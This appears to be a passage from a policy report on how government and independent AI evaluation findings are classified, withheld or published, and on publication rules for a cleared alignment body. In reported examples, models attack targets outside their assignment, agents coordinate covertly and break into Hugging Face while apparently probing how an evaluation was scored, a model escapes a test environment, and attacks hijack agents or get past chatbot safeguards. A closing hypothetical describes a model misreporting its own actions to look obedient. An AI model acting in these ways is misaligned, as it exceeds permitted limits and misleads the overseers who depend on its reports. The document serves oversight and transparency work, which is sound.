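Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that testers use to compare models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

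The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered model, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as access before the model's wider release. Under the order, the period ends earlier, when the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners" that it and the government choose together. Trump also ruled out using the framework as a licensing requirement.

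He did not require anyone to publish a result. The nearest provision covers sharing assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the text does not make clear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, took it to be the NSA director, though the sentence that names the director more naturally refers to the threshold. Whoever decides, a researcher without a clearance could not receive an assessment that stays classified.

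Developers hand over their models under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms meant to protect their trade secrets. If those terms also cover what testers learn about a model, the government might be unable to publish a result even after declassifying it.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. It can show whether a model is able to break into a computer, but not whether it would do so against its developer's wishes. Testers could still come across an alignment finding by accident, for example if a model attacked a machine outside the exercise. They would probably have to treat it as secret too, because it came from a classified test. The developer could run a similar test at its own expense and publish the results.

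### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August, and two days later the White House announced that the framework was complete. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was unclassified, although the benchmark and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

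The White House defended this by arguing that some tests involve classified information. TechRadar quoted it as replying that the rest being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". NNSA used the same distinction between "unclassified" and "public" against its disbanded committee in 2003.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed Freedom of Information Act requests on 7 August for the complete text, the participants, the terms and the legal authority. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that a related programme, GOLD EAGLE, depended on, and developers were already submitting new models for review. The group sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s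 secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

The government responded quickly with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. As of 15 September, the framework was still unpublished, and the group's lead counsel expected to agree a schedule for further releases "very soon".

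The White House has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, but it has not explained what an adversary would gain from knowing the terms on which companies take part. The exemption for internal deliberations, which NNSA used on JASON's plutonium summary, fits drafts and emails much better than a finished policy. Protect Democracy's counsel warned that secret criteria invite corruption. If officials favoured one developer, its competitors would have no published rule to check the decision against.

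### Secret tests and public results

Merve Hickok, who heads a research group on AI policy, opposes the order but gives the main reason for a classified benchmark. She writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) that classification prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A secret test also stays useful for longer, because if developers train models on text that includes the questions, a high score may show only that a model has memorised the answers. A developer who knew the threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

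Hickok objects mostly to how much else becomes secret along with the test. Participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, but smaller companies, academics and journalists will not know where the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Many security staff at critical infrastructure companies will not know either, although they have to prepare for attacks by models like these. Trump did not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO a role. Hickok also dislikes letting an intelligence agency influence which organisations get the most capable models first.

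She overstates when she writes that nobody can use freedom of information requests. The order doesn't change the Freedom of Information Act, and Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages. But those pages were so heavily redacted that she is nearly right.

The arguments for secrecy are mainly about test questions and thresholds, while most of the critics' arguments are about results and rules, so a tester can publish the results and rules without revealing the questions or thresholds. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, did this in October with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses that it developed with the government's AI testing centre. Scale keeps the questions private so that no model is exposed to them before being tested, but FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports the overall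 results for about 30 models. The best models answered roughly 67 percent of the questions accurately. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially dangerous.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the testing centre, openly runs a similar scheme. Researchers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The scheme shows that test questions can be kept hidden without being classified. But its first tasks involve analysing images in areas such as genomics and public safety, which are much less sensitive than hacking, so it doesn't show that every result is safe to publish.

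The NSA could reply that a hacking score is itself sensitive, because foreign spies could use it to decide which model to steal. That argument is strongest before a model's release, since afterwards the developer has often publicized the same information. For example, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it limited access to a small group of vetted customers because it considered the model too sensitive for wide distribution, International Business Times UK reported.

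Some critics want the tests to be public. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Jake Taylor's view carries some weight because the article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, credits him with establishing the government's testing centre. Public tests would give outsiders the most to check, but they would be the easiest to train a model on. Publishing a description of the method and a few retired questions would compromise the tests less.

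### The American centre since June

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the government's main public source of test results on AI models. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

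Later accounts support the report. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stated without qualification that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* said that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

The last description is too broad. The centre, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has published several things since June:

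- An assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the reported order to pause.
- A preliminary assessment in July, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.
- Ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI testing, issued in October with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
- A draft guide to measuring *uplift*, the extra help a model gives its user, on which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on 24 November.

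This list includes no assessments of American models. In late November, NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The pause therefore seems to apply to models from American companies. As a result, the public cannot read the testers' findings on the models that most Americans use, such as ChatGPT, even though the government tests these models before release.

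Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In a letter of 13 August to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI plan, the centre was to study these topics and publish "as appropriate", which lets officials stop publishing without changing the instruction. The same phrase governs sharing under the executive order.

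The government did not have to classify any of the assessments to withhold them. NIST's page assigns the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The testers work for the executive branch, so their superiors could tell them to stop publishing. An Academies committee is in a stronger position because its institution has a legal duty to publish. People outside the government appear to have a right to the centre's reports only through the Freedom of Information Act.

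Officials might have had a good reason for a short pause, because they were setting up a classified test of the same models and a public report on a model's hacking skills could have revealed what the test measured. That would not explain a pause that lasted five months or covered subjects other than hacking. Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's role, asked in June that the government let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's earlier reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

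The centre is also poorly placed to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials will alter or tone down its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more money and attention.

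### British evaluations

Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to publish results on American models. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

Unlike most cyber results, this was an alignment finding, because it concerned what the model did without instructions. It also came with several details that Senator Warner's remark about Mythos lacked: how often the attack happened, how an older model compared, that the targets were simulated, and that OpenAI's cyber filters had been switched off. Because the filters were off, the test shows what the underlying model tends to do, but not how often the product that OpenAI sells would do it.

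The rates don't help an attacker much, because someone who wanted to reproduce the behaviour would need the instructions, the simulated network and a version of the model without its filters. The British result therefore supports the argument that testers can publish how a model misbehaved and how often without revealing how to cause it.

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the two institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and repeat such a test without permission. According to Khanna, one researcher reported in August that the model had escaped a testing environment and reached the internet. Nobody outside OpenAI or a government could have checked the result for pre-release Astra this way.

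The institute also depends on companies and governments for access to models. In June it lost access to Anthropic's newest models under the American order on foreign nationals, International Business Times UK reported. In theory, the institute could also lose access to the next model if it publishes an unwelcome result. A company or government that can stop the tests can limit public findings without censoring the institute.

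### Four chatbots and the attack plans

GAO took a simpler approach and tested products that anyone could use. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning an attack. They randomly chose two chatbots to ask about a bombing and asked the other two about an attack on the electric grid. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or suspending the account, but the investigators got around the safeguards. They obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

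GAO dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November. The 61-page public text describes the scenarios and summarises how each test went, but leaves out the prompts, the instructions for the attacks and which chatbot was used in each test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO's Kevin Walsh gave safety as the reason for the omissions. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) quotes Walsh describing a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release anything and saying that staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

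Press accounts mention no restricted version of the report. GAO may not have needed one, since it could show the sensitive material directly to the companies that had to fix the problem. OpenAI certainly saw some of it, because it later tested its newer GPT-6 Astra with the requests that had produced 325 of the responses. OpenAI reported more refusals and safer answers, but GAO did not verify this result.

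GAO named the four chatbots it tested but did not say which one had helped with the bomb, which a hotel manager or a parent might want to know. A ranking would have been misleading, because GAO ran only one test per chatbot and used different scenarios. All four failed, so the main conclusion applied to each of them.

Readers can see much of the evidence for and against that conclusion. Outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, judged the plans, and GAO called them "largely viable". GAO also reported mistakes in them, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that matched no event. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed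 was outside its scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.

These objections matter because a plan that a trained investigator assembles from several sources is weaker evidence of what a novice could do. Readers know about them only because GAO sought the companies' replies and published them with the findings. The CIA treated dissenting views less fairly in its Iraq white paper.

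The report is about misuse. Walsh said the results showed that the products were "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". An alignment researcher would describe the problem differently, since the chatbots did what their users asked and the companies' restrictions failed. GAO could also test commercial chatbots for unrequested behaviour in the same way and publish the results. It could not do this for a model before release, or for one that only the armed forces use.

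### What companies disclose

Companies also publish some government findings. These may appear in a *system card*, the document a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests, or in a separate post. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.

CAISI's team found two new security flaws. The team at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following hostile instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

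This account is better than many official summaries because it states the conclusion, outlines the method and gives a success rate, and because OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating the flaws. But OpenAI chose which findings to describe, as companies also do in system cards. A company has much more reason to write about a flaw it has worked with the government to fix than to publish a government finding that it disputes or can't fix. This selectivity mattered less when CAISI could publish its own assessments of American models, because readers could compare them with the companies' accounts.

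It is harder for a company to leave an incident out of what it publishes, especially if the incident harms someone else. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, all published reports on the attack.

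METR's report described an alignment finding in unusual detail. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A one-line summary that "AI agents escaped a test" would have left out the coordination and the apparent motive, which other developers most need to know about.

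The evidence came from a company, so nobody had to declassify it. If the same agents had misbehaved in the NSA's classified test, a government official would have decided whether Hugging Face's users learned the cause.

The voluntary October practices from CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now cover such events. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives their definition of a *control incident* as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. Under them, companies should work with independent auditors, report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and share details with the public, "where appropriate, as early as feasible". If a company reported only to the government, the public would depend on the two agencies that now publish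 least about American models.

The table compares what the public can see from each source.

| Source | Conclusion | Method | Evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA benchmark | Secret | Secret | Secret | None required by the order |
| American centre | Public for Chinese models; apparently paused for American ones | Some general guidance public | Some findings on Chinese models | British institute joined the Kimi K3 test |
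| British institute, on Astra | Public | Main test conditions public | Rates for two models | Outsiders cannot repeat it on the pre-release model |
| GAO | Public | Scenarios public, prompts withheld | Summaries without chatbot names | Outside experts and company replies |
| OpenAI, on CAISI's test | Public, but OpenAI chose what to include | Outline of the attack | Approximate success rate | The government ran the test |
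| METR, on Hugging Face | Public | Investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning | Counts of agents and messages | OpenAI and Redwood published their own reports |

The danger of a subject does not explain these differences well. GAO dealt with bombs and still published 61 pages, while the American centre has apparently published no assessment of an American model since June, even on harmless subjects. The two sources that disclose least answer to the White House, while GAO answers to Congress.

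### What an embedded evaluator could publish

In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see failures during training that never appear in a finished product. They might also notice when a system card leaves something out.

Embedded evaluators' value to the public depends on what they may write. Amodei rightly distinguishes sensitive matter from merely unfavourable findings, but someone has to decide which findings are sensitive. A company could describe nearly any detailed account of a failure as commercially sensitive, because it shows how the company trains its models. An embedded evaluator would therefore need to be free to comment publicly on any cuts to its report, as METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

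Government secrets would be harder for evaluators to handle. Suppose the NSA shares its classified assessment of a model with a few cleared employees at Anthropic, and the company delays the model's release as a result. An evaluator without a clearance could report the delay but would not learn the reason. A cleared evaluator could learn the reason but might then have to submit later writing about the model for prepublication review. An evaluator who wants to publish freely may do better to avoid the NSA's assessment and run a separate test.

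## Publication rules for a cleared body on AI alignment

Unlike an outside evaluator, a cleared body cannot avoid the NSA's secrets, because its job is to read them. Its members can best negotiate publication terms before they start work, while the sponsor still needs their agreement. Nine rules, each short enough to write into a contract or a statute, would address most of the failures earlier bodies ran into.

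### Draft the public text first

*The body writes its report for the public and puts each secret in a separate, marked paragraph.*

The 9/11 Commission came close to this by getting its chapters cleared as it drafted them. A reviewer has less reason to classify a whole report, as the Department of Homeland Security did with the grid report, if the secrets are already separated from the rest.

Four senators once asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises secret surveillance, for public summaries of its rulings, in a letter described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Senators Ask Surveillance Court to Summarize Opinions*. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, replied in March 2013 that the facts and legal analysis were usually so intertwined that little of use would remain once the classified information was removed.

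An alignment finding could have the same problem if its main evidence were an intercepted message. But Walton was describing opinions that judges had written for readers with clearances. Authors who write the public text first still have time to look for open evidence.

### Give the body its own right to publish

*After a security review, the body may publish an abbreviated public version of its report without the sponsor's permission.*

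The Academies have this right by statute, but JASON does not, so the National Nuclear Security Administration could withhold JASON's unclassified summary on plutonium.

An agency that expects an unwelcome answer could, if it had to accept publication, hire a contractor who will never publish or ask a narrower question, and some agencies probably would. But agencies kept commissioning Academies studies after Congress created the publication duty in 1997, and Congress can also choose which body does a study, as it did for spent nuclear fuel.

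The right is also worth little if officials can replace the people who hold it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews surveillance programmes, had one member left in April 2026, after President Trump fired others. In a press release that month, Senator Ron Wyden (2026), who considers the firings illegal, complained that the board's new surveillance report omitted a secret interpretation of the law that the board had covered in the classified annex to its 2023 report. Officials would find it harder to remove the members of a body that picks its own, as JASON does.

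### Set a deadline with a consequence

*The sponsor has 60 days from receiving the draft to object to specific paragraphs, and the body may then publish the rest.*

The grid committee waited five years partly because nobody had set a deadline. Congress set one for the surveillance court's rulings but specified no consequence for missing it.

FISA Court rulings can change what a surveillance law means without the public knowing. In 2010 the Justice Department and ODNI set up a voluntary process to declassify important rulings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results* reports that the process had not yet produced any declassified records. The Federation's *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify* reports that Senator Jeff Merkley proposed an amendment in December 2012 requiring the government to write an unclassified summary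 of any order it could not declassify, but the Senate rejected it. Congress did not impose such a duty until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks showed how broadly the court had read the law.

Section 1872 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review each of the court's opinions that contains a significant interpretation of law. The director must then publish the opinion "to the greatest extent practicable", with redactions if needed. If national security requires withholding the whole opinion, the director must instead publish a summary of the interpretation. The Attorney General writes the summary and must state in it that it is not part of the court's opinion. In 2024 Congress required each review to end within 180 days of its start, but set no penalty for missing the deadline.

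On 17 March 2026 the court issued an opinion on Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the judge found serious problems with the tools agencies use to search this material for information on Americans. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the opinion by 15 May, in time for a debate on renewing Section 702, but it did not (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*). In June Wyden (2026) described the findings in a classified letter, which senators and their cleared staff could read at the Senate's security office before voting.

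The legal deadline passed on 13 September. The opinion was still secret on 27 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, and two senators had demanded a written explanation by 6 November. The delay did the agencies little harm, because the same court order let them keep collecting until March 2027.

The September date assumes that the review began on the day of the ruling. Congress did not require that, so officials could argue that they started later and still had time. That would be an awkward argument for Todd Blanche, who as acting attorney general told senators in July that he expected release "in advance of the statutory deadline". Wyden's bill, summarised in PRIA's *S4740*, would remove the ambiguity by counting the 180 days from the decision.

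The time limit for reviewing a cleared body's findings should run from a date that the sponsor cannot move, and the findings should be published when it expires. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a similar default for government reviews of AI models. The developer could release the model when time ran out unless officials invoked a defined legal authority and stated their basis.

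An overworked office could fail to catch a secret, as it could under an automatic deadline for prepublication review. Authors can reduce that risk by marking every paragraph that draws on secret sources. The default would not apply to those paragraphs, but it would apply to the conclusions, the open evidence and the recommendations, which sponsors have most often delayed. An agency head who needed longer could take one 30-day extension by identifying the paragraph that required it. Some risk would remain from facts that reveal a secret only in combination.

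### Require written reasons

*For each passage it withholds, the classification authority records the legal ground, the expected damage and the date or event that should end the secrecy. The public text includes as much of this as is safe.*

California has a similar rule for AI companies. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

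A company can make these redactions without an official's prior approval. The five-year rule partly makes up for this, because an investigator could later compare the redacted version with the original the company kept, and see whether it had hidden an embarrassing result as a "trade secret".

If the Department of Homeland Security had been required to give a reason for withholding each passage of the grid report, it would have had to explain why advising cities to plan for blackouts was dangerous. Officials could fairly object that a reason can itself reveal a secret. An enemy who reads "disclosure would endanger a source" learns that there is a source. Officials could avoid this by giving the full reason only to the body and to whoever hears an appeal, and publishing a vaguer one.

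Stock phrases are harder to prevent, because many officials would copy the same sentence into every box. A yearly count of withheld passages, sorted by reason, would at least show outsiders which reasons had become routine. De Mooy wants annual statistics on AI model reviews for a similar purpose, and argues that classification should not cover "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

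### Print dissents and an attestation

*A person who has read both texts, and whom the sponsor did not choose, signs a statement on whether the public one is faithful. The body prints every dissent.*

METR's reviews of Anthropic's redacted reports are the closest precedent. The surveillance opinion shows what can happen without such a reviewer. IBTimes UK reported that on 25 March, eight days after the ruling, officials issued a fact sheet crediting the FBI with 98.9 percent compliance on searches of Americans. None of the seven fact sheets that month mentioned the court's findings. The figure may have been accurate, but someone who had read the opinion could have told the public that it was incomplete.

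Even the summary that section 1872 requires comes from an interested party, the Attorney General. The Attorney General's department argues the government's side before the court, so the Attorney General may have to summarise a ruling against the government.

Wyden has acted as an informal attester by telling the public that secret texts contained something important. A neutral attester would be more persuasive, because Wyden is also campaigning to change the law and people who disagree with him can discount what he says.

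One objection is that a signature could make readers trust a claim they still can't check. Every possible attester also needs a clearance, which the government can withdraw. The attester should therefore answer only the narrow questions about conclusions, confidence, dissents and scope, and leave judgments about overall risk to the body. An outsider, such as the president of the National Academy of Sciences, could choose the attester.

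Publishing a dissent can also expose a secret, for example if a member doubts a particular intercept. The body could then say publicly that one member found part of the evidence unreliable, and explain why in the classified annex.

### Allow an appeal outside the sponsoring agency

*If the body disputes a withholding, officials from outside the sponsoring agency decide within 60 days.*

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, one of two federal bodies that do parts of this job, can overrule an agency's classification decisions. Its six members are senior officials representing the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, ODNI and the President's national security adviser. A clearance holder who thinks a marking is wrong must first challenge it within the agency. If the agency has not answered after 120 days, the challenger may go to the panel. An agency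 head who loses there can appeal to the President.

The panel has released at least part of what the agency had withheld in most of the appeals it has decided. But it has often been slow, and it can rule only on whether information is properly classified, so it could not have helped with the plutonium summary. If the Pentagon sponsored the body, one of the panel's six members would also represent the body's sponsor.

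The Public Interest Declassification Board can take a wider view, but it can only make recommendations. The President appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. Congressional committees can ask it to review a refusal to declassify. In 2008 Senator Ron Wyden asked the board to determine which portions of the surveillance court's key opinions the government should release (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*, 2008). The court had acknowledged that several "legally significant decisions" remained classified (Federation of American Scientists, *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*). Congress still had to pass a law on releasing such opinions in 2015.

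A cleared body on AI would do best if it had the panel's power and a deadline, and if the sponsor's representative stood aside. Its appeals should also cover unclassified information that an agency withholds under another label.

The panel's members run or advise secret programmes themselves, so they are hardly careless with them, and any bias they have probably favours secrecy. An agency might still object that outsiders do not understand its programmes well enough to judge the danger, which is a reason for the panel to hear the agency's experts.

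### Share details with vetted researchers

*A named office gives the restricted details to researchers who meet published criteria.*

Controlled sharing of the bird flu research failed partly because no organisation had agreed to choose the recipients. Officials carrying out Executive Order 14409 have made a different mistake, since roughly 100 organisations had early access to advanced models by August 2026 but De Mooy found no published criteria for choosing them.

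The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for these "trusted partners" after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. An alignment finding would be most useful to laboratories that can repeat the test and developers whose models may have the same fault.

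Each recipient could leak the details, and developers could misuse them. The office could first share the method with a few laboratories that do not sell models, and give it to developers only after those laboratories have confirmed the result.

If the details of a method are classified, recipients will need clearances and may have to submit their later papers for review. The body could avoid this by writing a restricted but unclassified description of the method, though Congress might have to provide a legal basis for the restriction.

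### Review withheld passages on a schedule

*An official re-examines each withheld passage every year, and within 60 days of the system leaving service.*

In 1992 Congress ordered agencies to periodically review the records they were withholding on President Kennedy's assassination and to publish an unclassified reason for each further delay. It created a temporary independent board to decide disputes and allowed only the President to overrule the board on executive branch records. All the records were due for release by October 2017 unless the President certified that release would cause harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed the release of some records after that date, but each had to make a decision because of the schedule.

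Without a schedule, files can stay classified for decades. In 2025 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was still telling the CIA to speed up declassification of files from the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s.

The classification order already lets an official tie the end of secrecy to an event, and the retirement of an AI model is a suitable one. The rule requires a review at that point rather than automatic release because developers often build a new model with the old one's methods, so the replacement may share the fault. Yearly reviews would also take up officials' time, but reviewing an annex with 20 withheld passages is much less work than reviewing an archive.

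### Narrow the members' duty to submit their writing

*Members submit for prepublication review only writing that uses secret information they learned in the body's work.*

This rule follows the distinction the appeals court drew in *Marchetti* between classified information and everything else an author writes. It would also give active alignment researchers less reason to refuse a clearance.

People forget where they learned things, so a member might honestly believe that an idea came from a conference when it came from a secret briefing. The body's security officer could keep a list of the secret points each member had seen. The list would itself be secret, but members could consult it before writing. Members could also deposit a dated account of their research plans when they joined, and work within those plans would need no review.

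This would not protect the government from a careless member who never checks the list, and reviewers would see fewer texts in which to catch mistakes. Existing criminal penalties for disclosure would still apply. Agencies would also have to change the forms that members sign, because a promise in the body's contract would not cancel a separate agreement with the CIA.

### How far Congress can force release

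A sponsor can agree to most of these rules by contract, and a President could impose all of them by executive order. The legal difficulty arises if Congress orders a release and the President refuses.

Presidents treat control of secret information as part of their constitutional role as commander in chief. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker denied a clearance, the Supreme Court agreed that this authority does not depend on a grant from Congress. But it added that courts traditionally stay out of such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress has some say. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Court had written that Congress could create its own classification procedures, subject to any limits from executive privilege. The next year, Congress overrode President Ford's veto to let judges examine whether agencies had properly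 classified requested documents.

No court has settled whether Congress can require a President to publish a particular secret. *Disclosure of FISA Opinions*, a Congressional Research Service report, noted that proposals to require the release of the surveillance court's rulings might raise separation-of-powers concerns.

Congress has usually avoided a test by giving the executive branch exceptions, such as the waiver in section 1872. A President may claim an exception even when the law doesn't include one. In 2023 Congress voted unanimously to declassify intelligence on possible links between a laboratory in Wuhan and COVID-19. President Biden signed the law but said he would carry it out consistently with his constitutional authority to protect national security, and ODNI published a ten-page report instead of the underlying documents. Two years later the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence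 included another declassification review on the pandemic's origins in its annual bill.

Congress can also publish classified information itself, starting with a vote by an intelligence committee. Under section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, adopted in 1976, a President who objects to a release by the Senate committee must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The committee or the Senate's leaders may then refer the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and can approve the release, refuse it or return the question to the committee.

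This procedure avoids the question of whether Congress can command the President, because senators publish the information themselves. The Constitution also protects them from prosecution for what they say in the chamber. But the committee must first have the information, and senators have been very reluctant to use the power. In 2014 the committee negotiated with the executive branch for about eight months before they agreed on redactions to the summary of its study of CIA interrogations.

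The threat of a vote could still help a cleared body if its contract required it to send the full report to the committee and the sponsor at the same time. A statute for such a body could adopt the Senate's test for an objection and let only the President stop publication, personally and in writing. The President would still make the final decision, but an agency could no longer block publication by failing to answer.

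Congress can also bargain with funding and expiring powers. De Mooy suggests that if the government repeatedly fails to report on its AI reviews, its authority to conduct them should lapse unless Congress renews it. Such a threat can fail, as when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 but surveillance continued under the court's March order.

### Independent assessors and other proposals

The Federation of American Scientists also proposes a check on the government's own judgement under Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE centre and part of the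 Institute for Defense Analyses, which formerly hosted JASON.

These centres already have secure rooms and cleared staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. However, they depend on the government, and the department that would appoint them includes the NSA. The centres could catch a technical mistake, but the public would hear about it only if they had a right to publish.

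The order is also a poor basis for a body on alignment, because assessors who followed it closely could spend all their time on hacking scores. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as building human values into a system, towards protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that companies' safety claims still rely entirely on tests that developers run or on evaluators they select. This slightly overstates the problem, since GAO and the British institute have both published their own tests. But the proposed remedy, a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators, would make it easier to find an attester with no ties to the author.

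Congress is considering other measures. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and more transparency, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposed a measure in 2025 that covers secrets in general. It would require intelligence agencies to notify Congress whenever they release information because the public interest outweighs the need to protect it. Those notices would show whether officials ever use this public-interest exception, which a cleared body might need to release its own findings.

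### The planning model's public report

Suppose the body studying the invented military planning model works under all nine rules. It drafts the public text first and puts the model's name, the headquarters and the 200 exercises in the annex. On day 50 the sponsor objects to three more items: the 9 percent figure, the word "military" and the mention of supply movements.

The sponsor must give written reasons. It can't describe any damage from the percentage, so it drops that objection. It argues that "military" and "supply" together would identify the model, because the armed forces use only one of this kind. The body appeals, and the panel keeps "military", which voters have an interest in knowing, and removes "supply". The body then publishes this:

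> We tested a language model that the US military uses for planning. In 18 of 200 exercises (9 percent), it left out or misdescribed one of its own actions. Nearly all the errors made it look more obedient than it had been, and we doubt that they were ordinary mistakes.
>
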